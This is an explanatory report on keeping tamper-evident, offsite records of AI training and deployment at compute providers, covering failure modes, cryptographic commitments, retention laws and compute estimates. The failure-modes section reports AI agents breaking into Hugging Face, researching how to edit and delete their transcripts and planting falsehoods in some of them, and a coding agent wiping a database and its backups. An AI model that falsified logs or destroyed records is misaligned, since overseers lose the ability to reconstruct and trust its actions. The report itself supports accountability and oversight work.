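# Keeping tamper-evident and offsite records of AI training and deployment at compute providers

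## What these records are and what can happen to them

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, on thousands of specialised chips called AI accelerators. The operator of such a data centre has evidence of which customer had the chips, how many, for how long, and how much power they drew. This evidence can help show whether a company trained a model it never declared, or whose model was behind an incident. It is useful only if an outsider can tell whether anyone has changed it, and if a copy survives when the operator loses or deletes its own. Records that let outsiders detect changes are called tamper-evident. Operators already keep much of this evidence, mostly for billing. Making it tamper-evident and keeping copies beyond the operator's reach are still mostly proposals, and few laws require both.

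### The compute provider and its customer

A compute provider is a firm that operates the data centres where AI developers train or run their models. The developer chooses the model design, data and code, and the provider supplies the buildings, power, network and accelerators. Developers rent these because building at this scale costs so much up front. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes record keeping as one of four regulatory roles for providers, alongside security, verification and enforcement. It defines a provider by its legal entity, so a firm with thirty sites counts once. It includes only services that give customers enough control of the hardware to run their own work, which excludes companies that only sell access to a finished model.

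A compute provider can see, for example, that a customer rented 2,048 accelerators for a month and used them heavily, but it normally cannot see the customer's code or data, which providers by design do not inspect or retain.

Sometimes the provider and the developer are one company. Meta, for instance, uses most of its computing power itself. Heim and colleagues include such firms because a developer could otherwise escape the rules by booking its own use as internal. When the provider and developer are separate firms, both have reason to check the invoice, since the customer disputes accelerator-hours it did not use (one accelerator-hour is one chip allocated for one hour) and the provider wants payment for every hour it supplied. A single company lacks this check, and the same managers are responsible for both the training run and the record of it.

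### What a training run and a deployment leave behind

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Records begin before the run, with a contract, an order for a number of linked accelerators, and a job submission that names the code, data and settings. During the run, instruments automatically measure power draw, utilisation and network traffic (telemetry), and the developer's software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that training can resume after a crash. Afterwards there are the finished weights, a log of how the training went, and an invoice. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that gathers some of these records automatically. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training parameters, and gets back the trained model, its metrics and a signed inventory of the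 inputs and outputs. So far the prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, which are much smaller tasks than training a frontier model.

A large training run is recognisable even to someone who can't see its code. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. They had in mind the long first phase of training on a fixed body of data. A run in which the model practises using outside tools would probably look less regular.

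Deployment means running a trained model to answer requests, whether from the public or from inside the company. It produces many small log entries. Each request's entry gives the time, the account, the model version, and sometimes the prompt and the answer. Other entries record administrators' changes to settings. Together they form an audit log, a time-ordered list of who did what. Microsoft generates such logs automatically for its Copilot assistant, covering both users' interactions and administrators' actions. If a developer rents the hardware, the developer holds the request logs, while the provider holds the telemetry and the records of accelerator-hours.

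### Keeping, verifying and reporting

Heim and colleagues identify three purposes for record keeping. Aggregated and anonymised usage figures show policymakers how much computing power AI development takes and who gets it (visibility). Regulators can link an account to a real legal entity and check whether the customer behind a large order is under sanctions or lacks a required certificate. After an incident, investigators can work out who was responsible (attribution) and where the fault arose (forensics).

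The forensic purpose had a large test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research then reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only after the investigators' second report had noted gaps, and that a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. All of this material came from OpenAI as the developer, and a provider that had only rented out the chips would have held no transcripts.

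Heim and colleagues also separate keeping a record from verifying it and from reporting it to a government. To keep records, the provider collects and stores certain data, much of which it already has, without actively processing it. Verifying means checking something, such as who the customer is or whether a workload matches its declared type. Reporting means passing information to an authority. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider report only under existing legal powers such as a warrant, with proactive reports reserved for cases like a very large training run. For example, if a customer declares that it will train several small models, a provider that only keeps records stores the declaration with the record of accelerator-hours. A provider that verifies also compares the two, and if the hours look more like one big model, it may then have to report the mismatch.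 A scheme can therefore report very little of what it keeps, which is relevant when customers object to record keeping as surveillance.

In this arrangement the provider mostly checks the customer. But a verifier (the auditor, regulator or treaty body that relies on the provider's records) also has to judge whether those records can be trusted.

### Five ways a record can fail

| Failure | What happens | Who could cause it | Safeguard that answers it |
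|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | A fault or a mistaken command wipes the record, or it never reaches the archive | An employee, a customer with control of the storage, or an AI agent with access; sometimes a software fault alone | Separate copies, alarms for gaps, practice at restoring |
| Deliberate destruction | Someone deletes the record to hide something or to do harm | An employee, an intruder, the provider's management, an AI agent | Copies that nobody at the provider can delete |
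| Later alteration | Someone changes a record after its creation | An employee, an intruder, the provider's management, an AI agent | Hashes that outsiders received before the change |
| False entry | The record is untrue from the start | A customer, an employee, an intruder, the provider's management, an AI agent | Comparison with independent evidence, including physical inspection |
| Omission | Nobody ever makes the record | A customer, an employee, an intruder, the provider's management, an AI agent; sometimes a design fault | Accounting for the whole capacity of the hardware |

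Large providers lose records by accident too. In September 2024, Microsoft's rollout of a bug fix triggered another bug in its internal monitoring software, some of which stopped uploading log data properly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reported that several weeks of logs were lost, while Cybersecurity Dive described a partial loss covering more than two weeks. Customers rely on those logs to spot intruders. Backups do not help if whatever deletes the original records can delete the backups too. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, a coding agent misread a routine task in April 2026 and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups.

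Insiders can also destroy records deliberately. On 18 February 2025, a Washington company that hosted data for federal agencies dismissed twin brothers. Over the next several hours they deleted about 96 government databases, according to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. In May 2026 the jury convicted one of them of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. The Department had earlier alleged that, about a minute after deleting one database, the other brother asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Someone who deletes records has reason to delete the log of those deletions too, so the log also needs a copy elsewhere.

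Alteration is harder to notice because nothing goes missing. An employee might remove a digit from the accelerator-hours or move a date past a legal deadline. AI agents might also tamper with records, though the evidence so far is modest. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the Hugging Face attack in July, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. No agent in those cases effectively erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, but METR warns that the catalogue relies mostly on public reports and may have missed worse cases. In the July attack, agents extensively researched how to edit and delete their transcripts. METR found small falsehoods in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The technique it describes made the entries false as they were recorded, so a check for later changes would have missed them.

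An alleged fraud in the server trade illustrates how records can be false from the start. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of them secretly bound for China, while false documents named the company as the end user. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse for the manufacturer's auditors, and two men used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas before a government inspection. These allegations are unproven and concern a server maker's sales, and no compute provider is accused, but they are relevant to anyone who keeps an inventory of accelerators. An auditor could have copied every serial number correctly and stored the list where no one could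 alter it, and the list would still have been worthless as evidence of where the real servers were. According to prosecutors, surveillance camera footage contradicted the staged inventory.

When a log omits an event, there is no bad entry to find. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* recounts how a researcher at the security company noticed in July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the access appearing in the audit log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower gap, in the details that audit events recorded about files in SharePoint Online, and reports that Microsoft has fixed it. Ordinary configuration can also leave gaps. SANS Institute's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) estimates that one default feed of Microsoft log data covers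 roughly 40% of the activity in the main audit log, with nothing in the feed to indicate that the rest is missing.

A reader therefore needs a total from another source to tell whether a log is incomplete. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes requiring declared workloads to add up to the data centre's whole capacity, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) relies on the same check to force an operator to disclose every workload.

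### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A billing line might read "customer 4471, 2,048 accelerators, 1 to 30 June, 1,474,560 accelerator-hours". A hash function turns this line into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which might begin 9f3a. The same line always produces the same hash. Changing 2,048 to 204 produces a very different hash, and no one can feasibly find another line that has the original hash.

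If the provider stores the hash beside the record, it can detect a damaged disk or an intruder who changes the record but not the hash. An employee who can edit both can avoid detection by computing a new hash for the edited record.

A digital signature partly solves that problem. The provider uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who lacks the secret key cannot sign the edited line. A customer who receives the signed line can also show that it came from the provider, since nobody else could have signed it. But the provider's managers control the key, so they can sign a new version in October and present it as the one from June.

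For that case, the provider has to send the hash to an auditor in advance, say on 1 July. The hash is then called a commitment. In December the auditor asks for the plaintext record (the readable line itself), computes its hash and compares the two. If the managers edited the line in October, the hashes will differ, even if the new version has a genuine signature. The auditor can't work out the customer's usage from the hash it receives in July, provided that the provider mixed a long random number into the line before hashing. Without that number, anyone with the hash could hash likely values one after another until one matched. A Merkle tree extends the method to millions of records by condensing their hashes into one.

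Designers of record systems already build on this. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed log for the actions of AI agents, stores commitments instead of sensitive values, so an operator can disclose a value later without storing personal data in bulk. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the verifier draws random samples from records that the provider has already committed to. Because the provider commits before it knows the sample, it cannot alter only the records that will be inspected.

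None of this makes a record true. If the June line understated the hours from the beginning, its hash will still match. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore has the verifier check both whether the provider could have tampered with the evidence and whether the claims are accurate. Some claims about cryptographic logs also overstate what they can show about completeness. *Mandato*, for example, promises that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. Linked hashes can show that no entry has been dropped from the log since the last commitment, but not that every action was logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) separates integrity from completeness partly for this reason, and notes that an agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log.

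### Preventing a change and detecting one

A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody could change. Access controls and write-once storage, which prevents a record from being altered or deleted before a set date, partly achieve this. They work well against a careless employee or an intruder with limited access, but much less well against the provider's management, which owns the machines and can always remove a disk.

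Tamper evidence is a weaker requirement than preventing changes. The provider may still be able to change its records, but not without being noticed. An outsider needs to hold only a commitment of a few dozen bytes, which protects the records only if the auditor checks them against it.

Detection also does not restore a record. If the June line disappears, the auditor's hash proves that the provider committed to something on 1 July, but nobody can recover the customer or the hours from it. A scheme therefore needs plaintext copies elsewhere as well as commitments. Without such a copy, the auditor cannot tell whether a software fault or a manager wiped the line, because the hash is the same in both cases.

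## Which laws require records, and for how long

AI laws in the EU and the United States require companies that develop or use AI systems to keep records. A compute provider that only rents out accelerators is instead covered mostly by older rules on cybersecurity, exports and tax, which set no retention period for training-run telemetry. Where rules do set a period for AI and cloud records, it mostly ranges from six months for logs to ten years for documentation. Few of the rules address tampering, and even fewer require a second copy.

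### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The most detailed duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) concern "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and systems that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market a "provider". This section uses "developer" instead, to avoid confusion with compute providers, and "user" for the organisation that operates the system, which the Act calls a "deployer".

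Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks, spot substantial modifications and monitor the system in operation. It mostly leaves the content of the log to the developer, except for remote biometric identification. There, the log must cover at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

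Articles 19 and 26(6) require developers and users to each keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. Suppose a recruitment agency runs a ranking tool on rented cloud servers. The agency must keep the logs it controls, and the tool's developer must keep any that reach it. The cloud company has no duty under either article, even though it stores the logs.

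Developers must keep documentation for much longer. Article 18 requires them to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on the market. The technical documentation must describe the computing resources used to develop, train and test the system, so it preserves a summary of the training run. Developers need not keep the logs behind that summary, because Article 12 covers events in the system's operation, not telemetry from its training.

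None of these four articles requires hashes, write-once storage or a copy with an outside party. Article 18 comes closest to protecting records if the developer goes bankrupt or closes down, because it requires each member state to decide how the documents will remain available in that case.

These duties are also not yet in force. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

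These requirements may still apply to a compute provider through a contract. Article 25(4) requires the developer of a high-risk system to agree in writing with suppliers of tools, services and components on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. It is debatable whether renting out accelerators alone counts as such a service. If it does, the developer could ask the provider for accelerator-hours or access logs, but the Act sets no retention period for the supplier.

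### General-purpose models

Large language models fall under a different part of the Act, which covers "general-purpose" models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Its duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Article 53 requires the developer to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process, the data, the computing resources used (for example, the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), the training time and the energy consumption. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most capable, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

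Article 53 sets no retention period, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, does. Signatories commit to keeping earlier versions of the model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. They also commit to controlling the documentation's quality and integrity and protecting it from unintended alterations. For models with systemic risk, signatories to a separate chapter also commit to keeping descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for ten years, and records of serious incidents for five years.

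Few AI rules contain an integrity clause, and this one is modest. It covers "unintended" changes, such as those caused by a faulty script or a careless edit, but not a manager deliberately rewriting a figure. A signatory can satisfy it with ordinary version control inside the company, without giving a commitment to anyone outside. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both operate their own large data centres and remain subject to the Act, but the Code's ten-year period for keeping model documentation does not apply to them.

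A verifier can check one entry in the Code's standard form directly against compute records. That entry is training time, given in both calendar days and hardware-days (one hardware-day is one accelerator working for one day). The June invoice for 2,048 accelerators and 1,474,560 accelerator-hours comes to 61,440 hardware-days. If a developer declared half that for a model trained only on those machines, a verifier with the invoice could ask the developer to account for the other half. This check is possible only while the compute provider still has the invoice, and the AI Act does not require the provider to keep it.

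### Older laws that do bind compute providers

The EU's cybersecurity law comes closest to a general logging duty for compute providers. Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which sets technical requirements under the NIS2 directive, binds cloud companies, data-centre operators and several other kinds of digital business. Where appropriate, their logs must include network traffic, privileged access, changes to critical configuration and backup files, physical access to facilities, and the use and performance of system resources. They must also log when anyone activates, stops or pauses a log, which helps expose deliberate gaps.

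The regulation requires these companies to back up the logs and protect them from unauthorised access and changes, so it goes further on integrity than the AI Act. But each company chooses its own retention period, and the purpose is to detect intruders. Records of resource use could show that thousands of accelerators ran at full load for a month, though a company could also comply with figures too coarse to show this. The same management can control both the logs and the backup, and the rule is not meant to stop changes that management authorises.

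China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term broad enough to include cloud companies, to keep network logs for at least six months.

Compute providers often keep invoices longer than any other record, because tax authorities need them. Germany, for example, requires most businesses to keep invoices and other accounting vouchers for eight years, and its Fiscal Code forbids changing an entry so that the original content can no longer be determined. Tax law protects the customer's name, the amount and the dates better than any AI law does. But an invoice for "cloud services, June" would meet the tax rules, so accelerator-hours appear on invoices only if the provider itemises them. A company that trains models on its own machines may not issue an invoice.

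### Export controls and sanctions in the United States

US export rules matter to compute providers because the most capable accelerators need a licence for many destinations. Under part 762 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, parties to an export must keep contracts, correspondence, financial records and similar papers for five years. The five years start from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a company ships accelerators abroad in 2027 and learns of a diversion in 2029, it must keep the papers until 2034. Once the Commerce Department or another agency has asked for a record, the company needs that agency's written permission to destroy it, even after the five years.

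Part 762 also has an unusually strong integrity clause. A company that stores electronic reproductions in place of originals must use a system that preserves the first image and records every change, who made it and when, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. This is close to a tamper-evident log, but it relies on the company to run the system honestly, because no outsider holds a hash to check the records against. SEC 17a-4, the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for brokers, is a closer precedent for write-once archives.

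These records show where the chips went but not what ran on them. The Commerce Department has traditionally not treated the remote use of a computer as an export of that computer, so providers need not keep part 762 records of an ordinary rental contract. However, the Department warned in May 2025 guidance that a provider may need a licence to rent out accelerators if it knows that a customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and certain other countries.

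The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill must still pass the Senate before it can become law. It would give the Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted chips. If it became law and the Department wrote rules under it, the five-year duty could extend to rental contracts. The bill itself does not require job logs or telemetry.

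Since March 2025, the US Treasury's sanctions rules have required anyone who engages in a transaction subject to US sanctions to keep full records of it for ten years, up from five. A compute provider that serves a sanctioned customer under a licence would have to keep that customer's contract and payment records for ten years, but the rule does not cover its other customers.

### Identifying cloud customers: the American proposals

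In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The records would have included names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and the steps taken to check them. Companies would have kept these records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

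The same proposal would have required a company to tell the Department if a foreign customer used its infrastructure to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have had to include an estimate of the number of computing operations and the expected dates of the training run. To comply, a compute provider would have needed to know more about a workload than billing normally reveals.

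The proposal was based on Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, which called for customer identification, and Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, which added the reports on AI training. President Trump revoked the second order on 20 January 2025, before the Department had issued a final rule, so only the customer-identification part still has an executive order behind it. The two-year period is not binding until a final rule appears in the Federal Register.

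Order 14110 had also directed the Department to collect reports from companies with very large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. The revocation ended the standing federal instruction to collect these capacity totals, which a verifier would want to compare with declared workloads.

California came closer to a statutory duty in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have covered operators of large computing clusters whose customers rented enough capacity to train one of the biggest models. Operators would have had to identify the customer, ask whether it intended such a run, record the internet address and time of each access, and keep records of their compliance for seven years. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting more to its approach to regulating large models than to its record keeping. SB 1047 remains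 a useful template because it put the duty on the cluster's operator and set a retention period, though it did not provide for cryptographic commitments or outside copies.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It drops the duties for cluster operators and applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks.

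SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention clause does not cover documents published in full or the raw evidence behind them, so a developer could summarise a training run honestly in one paragraph and delete the job logs the next day without breaking it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol, with its revisions, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. They would also have had to keep details of their safety tests for that period, in enough depth for an outsider to repeat them. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul replaced most of that text with language modelled on California's, and the retention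 duty appears to have shrunk to five years for redacted material. The change matters most for models that stay deployed for a long time. If a company deployed a model from 2027 to 2032, the original bill would have required it to keep the test records until 2037.

### The Justice Department's memorandum of December 2026

Federal prosecutors now have a reason to examine AI records even where no statute requires companies to keep them. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum from Attorney General Todd Blanche to all US attorneys and heads of the Department's divisions. Under one of its six principles, prosecutors are to assess whether someone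 could reliably work out from a company's records what its AI systems did and how people acted around them, including any instructions, decisions or warnings.

The memorandum specifically addresses zero data retention, under which the company running a model does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by service. Under the memorandum, prosecutors should ask whether a business's choice of zero retention was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the business kept other evidence. A business that uses a model to tidy up meeting notes could probably defend the choice easily, but one that lets an agent sign contracts overnight would find it harder unless it kept its own log of the agent's instructions and actions. According to Robinson, the sample questions for prosecutors include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions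 across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

The DOJ's AI guidance is not a retention law and sets no retention period. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the nine-page document as stating that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. Having poor logs is not in itself an offence, and separate laws deal with destroying evidence. The guidance does give companies an indirect reason to keep records. Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges, and Smalley reports that they may give credit to a programme that took AI risks seriously even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. A company with no records will find it hard to show that it had such a programme.

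The guidance could apply widely. The Department uses the term "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026, but Robinson notes that the underlying statutory definition covers many ordinary business tools. The guidance covers a compute provider when it uses AI itself, for example to allocate capacity or answer customers. When the provider only rents out hardware, its records matter mainly as outside evidence in a case about its customer. Records of accelerator-hours can confirm that a customer ran something on a given night, but they do not replace the prompts that are missing because of zero retention.

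### A comparison: how long US agencies keep security logs

The federal government has had to make the same trade-off between cost and evidence for its own networks. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had entered many organisations through SolarWinds, a supplier of network software. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31* recounts that the attackers had been inside federal networks for months, and that many agencies lacked the logs to reconstruct what had happened. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) responded in August 2021 with memorandum M-21-31, which required agencies to keep most kinds of log for 30 months, the first 12 in active storage and the other 18 in cheaper cold storage. Agencies had to keep full captures of network traffic, which are far bulkier, for only 72 hours. The basic requirements also included protecting and validating the log information.

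The Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had missed the deadline for meeting the full requirements. On 22 May 2026 OMB replaced the memorandum with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. OMB rescinded the old requirements immediately and told agencies to monitor their networks while "minimizing red tape and containing costs". According to PubKGroup, agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least 12 months.

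| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick access | 12 months | 6 months |
| Total retention | 30 months | 12 months |
| Approach | Detailed list of log types and periods | Priorities according to risk |

If an agency notices an intrusion 18 months after it began, logs of the intruder's first actions would still be in cold storage under the old rule. An agency that keeps only the new minimum would have lost them six months earlier. But only agencies that complied with the old rule had 30 months of logs, and a shorter period that agencies can afford may preserve more evidence in practice. *Logging has entered the AI era*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, defends the change on similar grounds, arguing that the old periods were neither practical nor cost-effective and that stored logs are of little help if analysts cannot search them quickly.

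The piece also explains that agencies may leave logs where they are, as long as security analysts can search them centrally. This avoids moving large volumes of data, but an intruder who controls the system may also control the only copy of its log, unless the agency makes another. Leaving logs in place is therefore a poor model for a compute provider's archive if the archive has to survive the provider itself.

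M-26-14 applies to federal agencies, but Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) lists national security, military and intelligence systems as exempt. The memorandum does cover systems that third parties operate on an agency's behalf, and PubKGroup concludes that cloud vendors are probably in scope. A compute provider that hosts an agency's model may therefore have to log that system, but the memorandum does not cover the provider's commercial customers. Agencies are still working out the details. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that each must submit an updated logging plan. Edwards's *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (2026) reports that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published a technical design in August to help them.

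### Where compute providers are not covered

The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on a company merely for operating the data centre where someone else trains a model. They don't require such a company to keep job records, accelerator-hours, power readings or a list of which customer had which chips, to give hashes to an outsider, or to store a copy outside its own control. A company that trains models in its own data centres is bound as a developer, so it must document the total computing used, but it need not keep the telemetry an auditor could use to check that total.

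The gap matters when an investigation starts late. Suppose a customer finishes a training run on rented accelerators in April 2028 and releases the model in September, and an incident in June 2029 leads investigators to ask whether the run was larger than declared. The developer's documentation will still exist, and the compute provider's invoice probably will too, because of tax law. But the provider may lawfully have deleted, within weeks of the run, the job records and power readings that investigators could use to check both documents.

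| Rule | Status | Who must keep records | Which records | Minimum period | Integrity or separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic logs of operation | 6 months | Neither |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Law, same dates | Developers of high-risk systems | Technical and quality documentation | 10 years from market release | Neither; states provide for bankruptcy |
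| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Law, applies since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | Model documentation, including computing used | None stated | Neither |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers that signed | Model documentation; serious incidents | 10 years; 5 years | Protection from unintended alterations |
| EU Regulation 2024/2690 | Law | **Cloud and data-centre companies**, among others | Security logs | Company decides | Protection from unauthorised changes; backup |
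| China's Cybersecurity Law | Law | **Network operators**, including cloud companies | Network logs | 6 months | Not compared here |
| German tax law | Law | **Most businesses** | Invoices and accounting vouchers | 8 years | Original content must stay recognisable |
| US export rules, part 762 | Law | Parties to controlled exports | Transaction papers | 5 years | Electronic reproductions must show every change |
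| US sanctions rules | Law | Parties to transactions under sanctions rules | Transaction records | 10 years | Neither |
| California SB 53 | Law | Frontier developers | Unredacted originals of redacted text | 5 years | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law, applies from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Apparently as in California | Apparently 5 years | Neither apparent |
| US cloud-customer rule of January 2024 | Proposal | **Cloud infrastructure companies** | Identity of foreign customers | 2 years after account closes or was last used | No outside copy |
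| Justice Department memorandum | Guidance, no new duty | Nobody; prosecutors assess what exists | Account of what people and AI systems did | None | Preservation once an investigation begins |
| M-26-14 | Federal policy | Agencies, including systems that contractors run for them | Security logs | 6 months searchable, 12 months retrievable | Logs may stay where they originate |

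## Choosing the records and estimating their cost

Few laws require compute providers to keep job records or power readings, so anyone who wants this evidence to last needs a record schedule, which lists what the provider and the developer keep, in what form and for how long. Hashes and telemetry cost almost nothing to store, and even a complete set of checkpoints costs only a few per cent of the rent for the accelerators. Staff and the computing time a verifier needs to check a run can each cost more than the storage.

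### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues sort the data a provider could keep into five categories. They drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Category | Examples | What it shows | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Who rented the hardware | Yes | Much of it |
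| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level | Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether machines worked together, and how hard | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node-level (inside one machine) | Utilisation of the chips, memory traffic | How much arithmetic the chips did | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
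| Workload-level | Code, data, training settings | What actually ran | No, by design | Providers have nothing to compare it with |

Billing records are the best place to start. A customer can register under a false name or reshape its job so that the power readings look different, but it can't use 10,000 accelerators and get a bill for 1,000. The last column covers only customers, but a provider's own managers can change any of these records.

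Customer details need more work because many of them can be fake. For the few customers that rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest checks like the ones banks make on high-risk clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company. The provider should keep the result of that check and the documents behind it. The payment card number adds little, so the provider can delete it much sooner.

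Telemetry helps to distinguish training from other work. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software trained on node-level data from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this result would hold in a commercial data centre, partly because researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could lead to a false report to a regulator. It therefore makes sense to keep the raw readings as well as the software's classifications, so that someone can reanalyse the readings with a better method.

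Two smaller records are also useful. A map of which machines could communicate shows which of them could have worked on the same training run. Totals of the data entering and leaving the cluster, which providers measure and sometimes bill for, can reveal that machines elsewhere took part.

### Estimating a training run from the bill

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for 90 days. The bill shows 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million accelerator-hours. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, at 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they run well below their peak. At 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

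10,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. If all the computing went into one model, this customer would reach the threshold on day 29. The whole run would stay below it only if the chips averaged less than about 13% of their peak speed, so the assumed utilisation hardly affects whether the customer reaches it.

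Developers may use the same method themselves. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include a hardware-based approach, and according to Mondaq, developers must document how they made their estimate.

The bill can also rule out a total above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only if the number format is known, and a bill does not show which format the customer used. In 16-bit arithmetic, these chips could do only 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations even at full speed. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, explains that halving the size of the numbers typically doubles a chip's speed, so the ceiling in 8-bit arithmetic would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

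Estimates also differ because they assume different peak speeds. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With Shavit's figure for peak speed, the same chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so Heim and colleagues must have assumed a slower chip. The provider should store the exact chip model and the assumed speed with any estimate, so that someone can redo it later.

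A verifier can compare the result with a second estimate based on the model itself. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with one trillion parameters would need about 5.2 trillion tokens to use 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.)

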